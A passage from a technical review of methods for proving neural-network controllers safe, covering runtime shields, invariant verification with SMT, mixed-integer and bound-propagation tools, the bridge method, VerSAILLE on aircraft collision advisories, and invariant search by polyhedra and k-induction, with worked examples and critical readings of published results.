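| 8-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The simulations had no failures, as expected, because they use the same model as the proof. They mainly confirm that the shield's code works.

Across all 15 systems, the added running time ranges from 2.03% to 21.31%, with a median of 5.23%. This is higher than the "less than a few percent" stated in the paper's introduction, but it is still a small overhead for a safety guarantee, provided the controller has computing time to spare.

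The results support the hypothesis that safety is easier than performance. Linear programs were enough to keep all 15 systems safe, but they settled more slowly than the shielded network on every one. The gap ranged from 3% on a motor to a factor of 3.5 on the self-driving task. Zhu and colleagues do not give settling times for the bare networks, so we cannot tell from their figures how much the shield slows the network.

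On every system but one, the shield changed at most 1,799 of five million decisions. The exception is a two-dimensional oscillator whose signal passes through a filter with 16 more variables. There the shield intervened 93,703 times, or in 1.9% of decisions. According to Zhu and colleagues, 74% of these interventions prevented an unsafe decision, and the other 26%, about 24,000, were unnecessary. They attribute the unnecessary interventions to the penalty for unsafe states. The network made many unsafe decisions on this system, so the search favored safety over imitation and found a program that differed more from the network.

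The 8-car platoon has a different problem. Its shield intervened 1,080 times although only 40 runs would have failed, and every intervention was justified. After each correction, the network chose another unsafe action at the next step, so the program had to correct it several times before the cars reached a state the network could handle. Training without a shield does little to teach a network how to act near the edge of the invariant.

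### Weak points of the argument

The proof covers the guarded system, not the network alone. The guarantee therefore holds only while the shield is running with a correct plant model and an accurate reading of the state, so the shield can't be switched off to save computing time.

A more technical gap appears when there are disturbances. The barrier conditions can handle them, because they apply to every possible transition. But the shield rule as Zhu and colleagues state it predicts only one next state, and wind or noise may produce a different one. The disturbed version of the two-variable example shows what can go wrong. The plant is

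x′ = y,  y′ = x + u + d

with a disturbance d between −0.2 and 0.2, and a state is unsafe if |x| is above 1. Under the program u = −1.5x, the square where |x| and |y| are at most 1 is an inductive invariant, since |y′| is at most 0.7. Suppose the state is (0, 0) and the network's action is u = 0.95. Without a disturbance the next state would be (0, 0.95), which is in the square, so the shield accepts the action. If d turns out to be 0.2, the actual next state is (0, 1.15). One step later x is 1.15, which is unsafe, and no action can prevent it because x′ = y.

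To be sound under disturbances, the shield has to check every state that the action could lead to. In this example, y′ could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.15. Part of that range is outside the square, so a sound shield would reject the action. This makes the shield more conservative, because it also rejects actions that would be dangerous only under the worst disturbance.

The invariant can also be much smaller than it needs to be. For the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues note that their invariant covers a substantially smaller region than the safety limits allow. The pendulum cannot recover from some of the states left out. Others may be left out because the linear program would not recover from them, although the network would, or because the solver found no proof. The network is not allowed to enter any of these states, so a weak program can keep a good network out of states it could handle safely.

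### Updating the shield during training

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) deals with both the disturbances and the restrictive invariant. Its method, Revel, also keeps the system safe during training, whereas Zhu and colleagues add the shield afterwards. A Revel policy combines a network f, a simple controller g and an inductive invariant φ for g. In state s, it uses the network's action f(s) if every state that could follow, under worst-case bounds on the plant, lies in φ, and uses g(s) otherwise.

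Revel starts from a safe controller that a person has written, together with its invariant, and then repeats three steps:

- **Lift:** train a network to imitate the current simple controller.
- **Update:** improve the network by ordinary reinforcement learning with the shield switched on. The controller and the invariant do not change, so every policy along the way is safe.
- **Project:** find a new simple controller that imitates the improved policy, and prove it safe with a new invariant.

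The new controller is piecewise linear. To find it, Revel divides the state space with flat cuts and fits a linear controller in each piece. Before each step of the fitting, it computes a box of controller parameters around the current ones and proves that every controller in the box is safe. If the step leaves the box, Revel moves the parameters back to the nearest point inside. Revel never verifies a network. Anderson and colleagues report that state-of-the-art tools could not verify any of the networks from their benchmarks within half an hour.

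They compared Revel with a version that keeps its first shield throughout. Revel did better on 4 of 10 control tasks, two by a wide margin. In a cruise-control task, the car with the fixed shield slowed down first, while Revel's car closed the gap to the car in front faster and braked later, still without a collision. Their analysis suggests one reason. When the shield acts, the outcome doesn't depend on the network, so the network learns nothing from it. The error in the training signal therefore grows with the probability that the shield intervenes.

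Two standard learning methods without safety proofs entered unsafe states during training on 8 of the 10 tasks. One of them, constrained policy optimisation, is designed for safe learning but averaged 9,906 violations per run on the pendulum.

The main drawback is computing time. On eight of the tasks, Revel spent an average of 87% of its time constructing new shields. On one task this took about seven hours, while training the network took 16 minutes. The experiments also use safety properties with a time limit, although the theory covers unlimited time.

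### Other ways to build the guard

Imitation ties the guard to the network's goals, which is a weakness when those goals have little to do with safety. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) found that imitation often fails to produce a verifiable program when the network has complex objectives. The two, who had both worked on the method of Zhu and colleagues, instead build the guard without using the network. They generate linear controllers with the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard formula from control theory for stabilising a system. They then search for a schedule that switches between these controllers every so many steps and keeps all reachable states safe. The shield compares all the states that could follow the network's action under bounded noise with the states that the proof covers, so it does not have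 the gap described above.

Xiong and Jagannathan also ran the tool of Zhu and colleagues on 20 of their benchmarks, and it found no verified controller within an hour on 13 of them. So the CEGIS loop's success on all 15 of its original systems does not carry over to other systems. The new method was much faster, but the comparison is not quite even because the older tool looks for a proof that covers all time, while the theorem about the new shield covers a fixed number of steps (500 or 1,000 in the experiments). The new method also requires a linear plant model, or a linear approximation with the error treated as noise.

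Their results are the best evidence on how shielding affects performance. They trained one set of networks with the shield on and another without it. The networks trained with the shield earned more reward on 19 of the 23 systems with reported rewards and less on the other four, in the worst cases only 60% as much. The shielded networks also beat the linear controllers alone on every system. Shielding can therefore improve a network's performance as well as reduce it. The improvement may come from wasting less training time on failures.

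Other work replaces the automatic search for an invariant with a person who understands the plant. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the example of a train that must stop before a point e on the track. An expert writes down which actions are permissible and proves in a theorem prover that they preserve

x + v²/(2B) ≤ e

where x is the train's position, v its speed and B its braking rate. This is the car's invariant again, with the braking distance written out. The train may accelerate only if it could still stop in time after accelerating for a whole control cycle. The proof treats time as continuous, so it also covers the moments between control steps.

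Their shield also becomes less restrictive as it learns about the plant. If the real braking rate is uncertain, the shield starts with a pessimistic value and raises it as measurements come in. The proof holds for any valid bound on the braking rate, so it still applies after each update. But a bound inferred from noisy measurements may be wrong, so the system is only guaranteed to stay safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε, where the user chooses ε. In four case studies, no shielded agent reached an unsafe state. When Feng and colleagues switched off the learning of bounds, so that the shield kept its worst-case assumptions, the policies performed worse in all four.

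The length of time such a probability covers matters greatly. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) builds a shield from a set where the state stays at each step with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is 0.001, this guarantees only about a 37% chance of staying in the set for 1,000 steps.

It is also possible to do without an invariant and look ahead. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, present SPICE, which learns a model of the plant from data and accepts an action only if some sequence of later actions would keep the system safe for a fixed number of steps. In one of their examples, a car travels at 0.9 and must not exceed 1. Each step adds 0.1 times the acceleration to the speed, plus an unknown error of at most 0.01. Looking one step ahead, SPICE assumes the worst error and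 requires

0.9 + 0.1a + 0.01 ≤ 1

so the acceleration a can be at most 0.9. If the network's action is 1, SPICE replaces it with 0.9, the nearest safe value. A fixed backup program might have braked instead. The car also has to be able to stay below the limit at the following step, which it can do by slowing slightly. SPICE does not need a plant model in advance, but both its model and its time horizon are limited. In the experiments it led to far fewer violations than methods that predict safety with a neural network, but it did not eliminate them.

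*Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a tool that divides the state space into finitely many cells and computes which actions to allow in each. Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so the tool can compress the table into a decision tree. It uses simulation to estimate where the system goes from each cell, which is fast but weaker than a proof.

### Deploying the simple policy itself

If a simple controller is easy to verify, one could improve it until it performs well and deploy it without a network or shield. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *VESPA*. They argue that shielding only moves the verification problem to the shield, which must itself be safe and must stay in place after deployment.

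Their policies are decision trees, which compare one state variable at a time with a threshold and give a fixed action at each leaf. Such a tree is much easier to analyse than a network because its thresholds cut a box of states into smaller boxes, each with a single action. VESPA follows these boxes step by step. If one reaches an unsafe state, VESPA traces it back several steps and starts half of the new training runs from the states it finds there, so the policy learns to handle the situations that led to the failure.

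On CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, the aim was to prove policies safe for 200 steps. The original policies were provably safe for 63.8 steps on average, and VESPA raised this to at least 92.7. The same training without the counterexamples reached at least 85.2. No policy was proved safe for the full 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The extra safety also lowered the average return from 496 to 423, out of a maximum of 500.

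On MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to swing its way out of a valley, VESPA produced a fully verified policy in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 without the counterexamples. The average return rose from 84 to 92. For this task, proving a policy "safe" means proving that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps, rather than that it avoids some set of states.

König and colleagues also show that a high return is weak evidence of safety. They selected six CartPole policies with nearly perfect returns and could not verify any of them for 200 steps. One of the six failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test with 1,000 runs would almost certainly have missed the failures.

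These proofs cover a limited number of steps because VESPA follows runs forward and does not look for an invariant. Zhu and colleagues also have a CartPole task, with different safety limits, and in 17 minutes of computing they obtained four linear programs with a proof of safety for unlimited time. The figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that an invariant is worth having even when the policy is simple. VESPA can drop the shield only because it drops the network too, so anyone who needs the network's performance and does not want to rely on a shield still has to verify the network.

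## Second position: prove the invariant for the network itself

The alternative to guarding a network is to prove, before deployment, that it can run without a guard. This requires an inductive invariant of the closed loop that the network itself forms with the plant.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, point out that this approach also works where there is no obvious fallback strategy, which a shield needs. They add that verification can expose unsafe behaviour that tests miss. For example, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it did not crash in 30,000 time steps. Their verifier then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the state space. The simulated gusts were uniformly random, so the sequences that would have exposed the flaw almost never occurred.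 A shield could have prevented the crashes, but it would not have shown the designers in advance how bad the policy was.

The proof covers only one set of weights, so engineers who retrain the network have to verify it again. A shield's proof still holds after they replace the network.

### The inductiveness query

Suppose we have a candidate set I. The initial and safe conditions do not involve the network and are usually easy to check. To check the inductive condition, we must answer one query: does any state in I have a successor outside I? If none does, the proof is complete.

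If such a state exists, the network may still be safe, because runs may never reach it. The earlier candidate |x| ≤ 1 failed at (0, 5), which is unreachable, so the fix was to change the set rather than the network.

The two-variable system shows how programs answer the query. Its closed loop is

x′ = y,  y′ = x + u,  u = −1.5 ReLU(x) + 1.5 ReLU(−x)

and the candidate is the square where |x| and |y| are at most 1. Since x′ = y, the new x always stays within bounds. It remains to show that y′ does too. By hand this is easy, because y′ = −0.5x, but a program has to get there through the two ReLUs.

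### Exact answers from SMT and mixed-integer solvers

An SMT solver takes the query as a formula and considers two cases for each ReLU, active and inactive. In the example, if x is positive then y′ = −0.5x, which is below −1 only if x is above 2, and no such x lies in the square. The same reasoning rules out negative x, so the formula has no solution and the square is inductive.

This answer involves no approximation, and some solvers also accept nonlinear plants. But the number of cases can double with every ReLU. Teuber and colleagues gave six general-purpose solvers a query that included a cruise-control network with 256 ReLUs and the square of the speed. Three had not finished after 12 hours, one ran out of memory, and two returned "unknown".

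Mixed-integer programming is optimisation under linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. To describe r = ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, one adds a variable b that must be 0 or 1, and requires

r ≥ 0,  r ≥ x,  r ≤ b,  r ≤ x + 1 − b

If b is 1, these constraints force r = x, and if b is 0, they force r = 0. The solver then looks for the largest and smallest possible y′. It first allows each b to be any number between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. For the example, this gives a maximum of 0.75. The true maximum is 0.5, but 0.75 is below 1, which is enough to prove the upper bound. The lower bound follows by symmetry. When the first bound is too loose to prove the invariant, the solver sets one of the b variables to 0, then to 1, and solves both smaller problems.

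The constraints must be linear, so a nonlinear plant has to be approximated first. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write that mixed-integer methods are limited to relatively shallow piecewise-linear networks, and that both kinds of solver make little use of graphics processors, which can do thousands of similar calculations at once.

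### Bound propagation

Bound propagation trades exactness for speed. It computes limits on the next state that are guaranteed to hold but may be wider than necessary. If these limits still lie inside the candidate set, the set is inductive.

The simplest version passes intervals forward through the network. On the square, this gives y′ a range of −2.5 to 2.5, the same range that made the proof fail earlier. The range is this wide because the interval method combines x = 1 with u = 1.5, even though the network outputs −1.5 when x is 1.

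To avoid this, the verifier can keep the bounds symbolic, as linear functions of the state. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. Then two straight lines enclose its output:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L)

The lower line is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. For the example, L is −1 and U is 1. To bound y′ from above, the verifier uses the lower line for ReLU(x), which has a negative weight, and the upper line for ReLU(−x):

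y′ ≤ x − 1.5αx + 0.75(1 − x) = 0.75 + (0.25 − 1.5α)x

The terms in x now partly cancel, which cannot happen with intervals. With α = 1 the bound is 0.75 − 1.25x. At x = −1 this equals 2, which is better than 2.5 but still too high.

The verifier then splits the square at x = 0. On the right half, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(−x) is zero, so no approximation is necessary. The symbolic calculation gives y′ = −0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0. On the left half, y′ lies between 0 and 0.5, which completes the proof. The proof needs both the split and the symbolic calculation. With plain intervals, the same split gives a range of −1.5 to 1 on the right half, so the proof still fails.

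A better slope would have made the split unnecessary. With α = 1/6, the coefficient of x is zero and the bound on the whole square is 0.75, the same as the first answer from mixed-integer programming.

### Branch and bound in α,β-CROWN

The verifier α,β-CROWN applies this method to networks of realistic size. It works backward from the output to the input, replacing each nonlinear operation with a pair of lines. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. The result is a linear bound, whose worst value over a box of states is easy to find because it occurs at a corner.

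If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier cuts the box in two and bounds each half, repeating this until it has proved every piece. Li and colleagues describe two ways to choose the cut. One halves the longest side. The other also takes into account how strongly the linear bound depends on each variable, and usually works better. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

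Before any of this, α,β-CROWN uses gradient descent to look for a counterexample, since finding one makes the other steps unnecessary. If it finds neither a counterexample nor a proof within the time limit, it returns "unknown".

The verifier only accepts boxes as input, whereas barrier certificates usually describe curved sets. Enclosing the set in a box and requiring every state in the box to have a successor in the set is too strict, because the requirement can fail at states outside the set. In the example, the ellipse x² + 2y² ≤ 1 is inductive and fits inside the square, but the square's corner (1, 1) leads to (1, −0.5), where x² + 2y² is 1.5. Li and colleagues therefore check that every state in the box is either outside the set or has a successor inside it. The corner satisfies this condition because it lies outside the ellipse.

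### A bridge between network and plant

When Zhou and Tripakis began their work, no existing tool handled the whole query well. SMT solvers could represent the plant but were too slow on the network. Network verifiers accepted only a narrow range of constraints, and most could not add a network's output to its input, which a simple rule such as x′ = x + 0.1a requires.

Their solution is to split the query in two. They introduce a condition on states and actions, called a bridge, and check that:

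- for every state in I, the state and the network's action satisfy the bridge;
- for every state and action that satisfy the bridge, every successor is in I.

The first check does not involve the plant, the second does not involve the network, and together they imply that I is inductive. Conversely, if I is inductive, some bridge exists, because one can be defined by requiring that the state is in I and the action is the network's output for that state. That bridge is useless in practice because it puts the entire network back into the second check.

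A bridge that mentions only the action is simpler but often too weak, because it doesn't record which actions go with which states. In the example, it can only limit u to between −1.5 and 1.5, which does not rule out the combination x = 1, u = 1.5.

Zhou and Tripakis build such a bridge automatically. On the example, their algorithm would proceed as follows:

1. Bound the action over the whole square. The range is −1.5 to 1.5, and the plant check fails because y′ could reach 2.5.
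2. Cut the square into quarters. On the two right-hand quarters, u is between −1.5 and 0, so y′ could be as low as −1.5. The check fails there, and by symmetry on the left.
3. Cut each quarter into four. Each piece is now 0.5 wide in x, like the four strips that proved the square inductive earlier, so all 16 pieces pass.

The list of pieces with their action ranges connects the tools. This method needs several cuts, whereas symbolic bounds on the whole loop needed only one, because it discards the exact relation between x and u and has to recover it with smaller pieces. The advantage is that each tool works only on the kind of problem it was built for.

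The algorithm can also prove that a candidate is not inductive. If every action in a piece's range takes every state in the piece out of I, then the network's real actions do so too. If only some combinations of state and action leave I, the range may be too wide, and the algorithm cuts the piece again. This may never stop. For instance, if a successor lies exactly on the edge of I, even slightly loose bounds will include points outside I, however small the piece.

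### Experiments with the bridge

In the test problem, an object moves in a plane. The network outputs two numbers, a and b, and the plant is x′ = x + 0.1a, y′ = y + 0.1b. The object must stay in the rectangle with x from 0.22 to 0.98 and y from 0.54 to 0.98. The candidate invariant is a slightly smaller rectangle, with x from 0.25 to 0.95 and y from 0.55 to 0.95. In a second version, the plant multiplies each movement by an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1.

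Zhou and Tripakis trained nine networks for each version, from two layers of 32 neurons to two layers of 1,024. The SMT solver Z3, given the whole query at once, took 52 and 40 seconds on the smallest networks. It reached the one-hour limit on every network with more than 56 neurons per layer. The bridge method finished each of the 18 checks in 0.42 to 5.23 seconds. It proved the rectangle inductive for 17 networks and showed it was not for the other, which had two layers of 128 neurons.

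Larger networks did not always need more cuts. In the first version, the network with layers of 1,024 needed 38 cuts, while the one with layers of 512 needed 60. The number of cuts apparently depends on the network's behaviour as well as its size.

These times are impressive, but the task is easy in other respects. It has only two state variables, the plant can be written as one line of arithmetic per variable, and a rectangle chosen by hand happens to work. The comparison is also with a general-purpose solver, so it shows that splitting the query is much better than not splitting it, but not how the method compares with specialised alternatives.

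Network verifiers have since become more flexible. Li and colleagues give α,β-CROWN the policy, the plant and the certificate as one expression, and treat a disturbance as an extra input that ranges over its own box. The restrictions that made the bridge necessary in 2023 have partly disappeared, but the bridge remains useful when the plant has a form that an SMT solver accepts but the verifier does not.

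### VerSAILLE: check the network against a proved rule

The bridge method works in fixed-length steps. VerSAILLE, by Teuber and colleagues, also covers the time between the controller's decisions. It splits the proof at a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are allowed in each state without choosing one.

Prebet and colleagues illustrate it with a car whose position p must stay positive. The controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds. The envelope allows any v for which

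p + Tv > 0

The car moves in a straight line at constant speed until the next decision, so if p is positive now and after T seconds, it is positive at every moment in between. The condition p > 0 is therefore an inductive invariant for every controller that obeys the envelope.

A person writes this argument in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that contain differential equations, and proves it with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The statement has the form

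initial → [(envelope; plant)*] safe

The star means that the envelope and the plant alternate any number of times, and the square brackets mean that the result is safe for all allowed actions and disturbances.

Another tool, ModelPlex, then turns the envelope into a formula that tests whether a given action is allowed. A shield would evaluate this formula at runtime, for one state at a time. VerSAILLE instead checks it in advance for every state in the invariant. For the car, with v⁺ as the network's output, the check is

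p > 0 → p + Tv⁺ > 0

The main theorem states that if the envelope is proved safe, and a sound verifier finds no state in the invariant where the network's action breaks the formula, then

initial → [(network; plant)*] safe

also holds. The reason is simple. Everything the network does from a state in the invariant is something the envelope allows, so the proof for the envelope applies to the network as well.

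Realistic envelopes contain squared speeds and many nested cases, which most network verifiers do not accept. Teuber and colleagues built NCubeV to handle them. It encloses each curved condition between straight lines, divides the input space into regions that do not overlap, and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. Some of the counterexamples this verifier returns are false alarms caused by the straight-line approximation. Within each counterexample region the network is a single linear function, so an SMT solver can check the original condition there with only a few variables, however large the network is. This check makes the method complete for piecewise-linear networks, meaning that it always reaches an answer given enough time.

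### Results on aircraft collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons, and the previous advice determines which network is used next. Other researchers had already proved that staying within a suitable envelope prevents near collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

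The analysis assumes that the other aircraft flies level, and it leaves out the advice "clear of conflict". Two of the eight networks passed.

| Previous advice | Result | Counterexample regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
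| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one counterexample, the pilot is already following advice to climb when the network's advice changes to a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. Six seconds later the aircraft nearly collide, which different advice would have prevented. The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check on counterexample regions because the linear approximation alone produced false alarms. When the other aircraft could also climb or descend, Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed.

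These failures are more informative than a few bad test runs. The verifier lists every region of the analysed range where the network violates the envelope, so engineers know where to retrain it or take control away from it.

### What people have to supply

The bridge method and α,β-CROWN need a plant model and a candidate set. Once these exist, the check is automatic. For the moving object, the candidate was a rectangle that was easy to guess, but for most plants, finding a candidate is the hard part.

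VerSAILLE takes more work, because someone has to model the plant in differential dynamic logic, find an envelope and an invariant, and guide a theorem prover through the safety proof. For a car following another on a motorway, the condition of Prebet and colleagues distinguishes three cases according to how hard the car is braking and whether it will stop before its next decision. They also had to simplify the resulting formula, because it contained clock variables that are not inputs to the network, and prove that the simplified version was equivalent. The work is worthwhile when it can be reused. The aircraft envelope came from earlier research, and a proved envelope works for any number of networks.

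*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* gives an idea of how much work a new problem takes. In its main example, a network chooses drug doses, and the drug's concentration in the patient's blood must never exceed a limit. The network must choose each dose so that the current concentration, plus the peak the new dose would cause on its own, stays within the limit. The doses must also be far enough apart that each reaches its peak before the next is given. All earlier doses are then already wearing off when a new one arrives, so the sum is an upper bound on the concentration until the next dose. This argument takes a few sentences, but the formal proof is about 1,200 lines long. The paper also connects the network check to the safety proof inside the theorem prover, a step that VerSAILLE does with pen and paper.

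Some plants cannot be verified this way even with this effort. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes a small drone, modelled on a gliding seed, whose aerodynamics are too complex for infinite-time tools such as KeYmaera X. Of the available tools, one did not support unlimited time and another did not support differential equations. The researchers had to replace the property they wanted with two simpler ones, one that ignores the overall dynamics and one with a time limit.

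### When the network fails the check

A safety proof can succeed only if the trained network is safe, and many are not. The airship and six of the eight aircraft networks failed, as did both motorway networks that Prebet and colleagues trained. Simulations of the first motorway network produced 538 crashes in the standard environment, including some that braking would have avoided. Teuber and colleagues say the main obstacle to further case studies is the shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time.

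The counterexamples can help repair a network. The cruise-control network with 256 ReLUs chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs, and some of these actions led to crashes. Teuber and colleagues retrained it, starting about 13% of the runs in the counterexample regions. After two rounds, NCubeV took 124 seconds to prove it safe for a trip of any length, except at very small distances from the car in front. They also tried four tools that follow runs forward, and only one proved anything. It took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving from 0.009% of the states.

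The new proof has two gaps. First, it covers only a limited range of distances and speeds, because the network was trained on that range, and it excludes any run that leaves that range. Second, the network still fails at some small distances. Teuber and colleagues suggest handling these with a backup controller that performs an emergency stop, so even this network would keep a small shield.

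## Finding an invariant for a network that is already trained

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN can check whether a given set is inductive, but someone has to supply the set first. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) considers a regulator who receives a finished controller from a vendor and has to decide whether to certify it. The regulator cannot retrain the network to make the proof easier, and it is hard to tell from the weights which set to try.

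The reachable set of a safe system is always a suitable invariant, but computing it exactly, step by step, may never end. If the program over-approximates each set in the right way, the next set may fit inside the earlier ones, which ends the search.

### Growing polyhedra until they stop

Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, use polyhedra for this rounding. The user chooses a finite list of directions, called a template, and every face of every polyhedron must be perpendicular to one of them. The polyhedron around a set X contains the states s for which

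δ · s ≤ the largest value of δ · x over all x in X

for each direction δ in the template. With two variables, the directions ±x and ±y give boxes, and adding the four diagonals gives octagons.

The policies choose from a short list of actions, such as "accelerate" and "brake". The search works as follows:

1. Start with X₀, the set of initial states.
2. For each polyhedron in the current set Xₜ and each action, consider the states where the network picks that action. Use mixed-integer programming to find how far their successors extend in each direction of the template. These limits define a new polyhedron, and all the new polyhedra together form Xₜ₊₁.
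3. If Xₜ₊₁ contains an unsafe state, stop without an answer, because the rounding may have added that state.
4. If Xₜ₊₁ lies inside the union of X₀, …, Xₜ, stop and report that the system is safe. Otherwise go back to step 2.

When the search succeeds, the union of X₀, …, Xₜ is an inductive invariant. It contains the initial states and no unsafe ones, and every successor of a state in one of these sets is in the next set, and therefore in the union.

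The system that rotates the state by 45 degrees at every step shows why the directions matter. If boxes enclose the states reached from the initial square, where |x| and |y| are at most 1, the boxes never stop growing. With octagon directions, the first step gives exactly the diamond |x| + |y| ≤ √2, and the second returns to the original square, so the search ends. The union of the square and the diamond is an inductive invariant in which |x| never exceeds √2.

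A more realistic example is cruise control, where a network must keep a car from hitting the car in front. A box records the possible positions of each car separately. As these ranges widen, they overlap, and the search reports a possible crash. Octagons avoid this false alarm because they can record the distance between the cars. But they also record the cars' positions on the road, and the cars keep moving forward, so every step adds new states and the search never ends. Bacci and colleagues therefore designed a template that bounds the distance between the cars, their relative speed and their accelerations, but not their absolute positions. The resulting polyhedra extend infinitely far along the road, so the search can stop.

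Choosing a good template thus means deciding what to leave out of the invariant. This requires knowledge of the plant but not of the network, so a certifier can reuse one template for many controllers of the same plant.

Bacci and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons and limited the search to 300 seconds per network. The last two columns of the table give averages over the successful proofs.

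| Plant | Variables | Template | Proved safe | Steps until the search stopped | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 2 | boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | 6 | custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | 6 | custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | 4 | custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | 4 | custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

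Boxes and octagons failed on every cruise-control and cart-pole network. A simpler method also failed on all of them. It first computes the range of observations that leads to each action, then analyses the loop using only those ranges.

The method of Bacci and colleagues gives no answer when a polyhedron touches an unsafe state or time runs out, so some of the 17 networks it didn't verify with slightly wrong sensors may still be safe. They interpret the drop from 20 to 5 as a loss of safety and write that only a small fraction of the agents stay safe under these sensor errors, but their method can't show this.

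The cart-pole proofs also cover less than the usual task. The template bounds only the pole's angle and angular velocity, and Bacci and colleagues removed the limits on the cart's position. Their invariant shows that the pole stays up, but not that the cart stays on its track.

### Starting from all states instead

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) runs two searches at the same time. The first grows a set from the initial states, much like the method of Bacci and colleagues but without a template. The second starts from the set of all possible states and shrinks it by applying the closed loop repeatedly. If every state that remains after t steps is safe, then no run can be unsafe from step t onwards, wherever it began, so it is enough to check the first t steps from the initial states.

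The two-variable system, with x′ = y and y′ = −0.5x, shows how this works without anyone guessing a bound on y. Suppose the whole state space is the square where |x| and |y| are at most 2, which the system cannot leave. After one step, |x| is still at most 2 but |y| is at most 1. After two steps both are at most 1, so every remaining state is safe. The first two states of any run from the initial square are also safe, which completes the proof.

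Hosseini and colleagues apply both searches to recurrent networks, so a state includes the network's memory as well as the plant's variables. For three cart-pole policies, they checked whether the cart always stays within 1 unit of the centre while the pole's angle stays below a limit, trying four limits from 4.5 to 18 degrees. The policy with two layers of 16 neurons passed for all four limits, in 5 to 12 seconds each. The policy with one layer of 16 failed for all four. For the policy with one layer of 32, the search found a proof only for the tightest limit.

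These results are promising but hard to interpret. A proof for the tightest limit also covers the looser ones, so it is odd that the search timed out on two of them. Three of the proofs come from the search that starts with all states, and it ended after one step. The stated range of cart positions is −4.8 to 4.8, but a cart at 4.8 cannot get within 1 unit of the centre in one step. Either the search started from a smaller set than the stated range, or these three proofs are wrong.

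### Induction over several steps

Another way to avoid guessing a bound on y is to keep the simple property and use a stronger form of induction. In the two-variable system, y is the next value of x. Writing x″ for the value of x two steps ahead, the system becomes

x″ = −0.5x

The property "|x| is at most 1" is not inductive over one step, as we saw with the state (0, 5). But if it holds for two successive states, so that |x| ≤ 1 and |x′| ≤ 1, then |x″| = 0.5|x| ≤ 0.5, and it holds for the third state too. It holds for the first two states of every run because x and y both start between −0.5 and 0.5, so it holds for every later state as well.

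This is k-induction with k = 2. In general, one proves that the property holds for the first k states of every run, and that whenever it holds for k successive states, it holds for the next one. The method still uses the bound on y, but finds it automatically. Since x′ = y, assuming |x| ≤ 1 and |x′| ≤ 1 is the same as assuming that (x, y) lies in the square that served as the invariant before.

For some safe systems, k-induction cannot prove safety for any value of k. Suppose a system starts at 0, follows the rule x′ = 2x and is unsafe when |x| exceeds 1. It never leaves 0, but a run from 1/2ᵏ would be safe for more than k successive states and then become unsafe, so the second condition fails for every k. The set containing only 0 is an inductive invariant, but k-induction on |x| ≤ 1 cannot find it.

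Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built k-induction into their tool whiRL 2.0. The tool alternates between two queries. The first uses bounded model checking to search for a violation within k steps of an initial state. The second searches for k successive states, starting anywhere, that would break the induction. The property is false if the first query finds a violation, and true if neither query finds anything. Otherwise the tool increases k by one and tries again.

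Each query contains a copy of the network for every step, which limits k. Amir and colleagues keep the queries manageable by choosing controllers for computer networks. These controllers are small, and their inputs overlap from one step to the next. Their main example, Aurora, decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. It has 48 hidden neurons and 30 inputs, which are three measurements for each of the last ten decisions. At each step the newest measurements replace the oldest, so successive inputs share nine tenths of their content.

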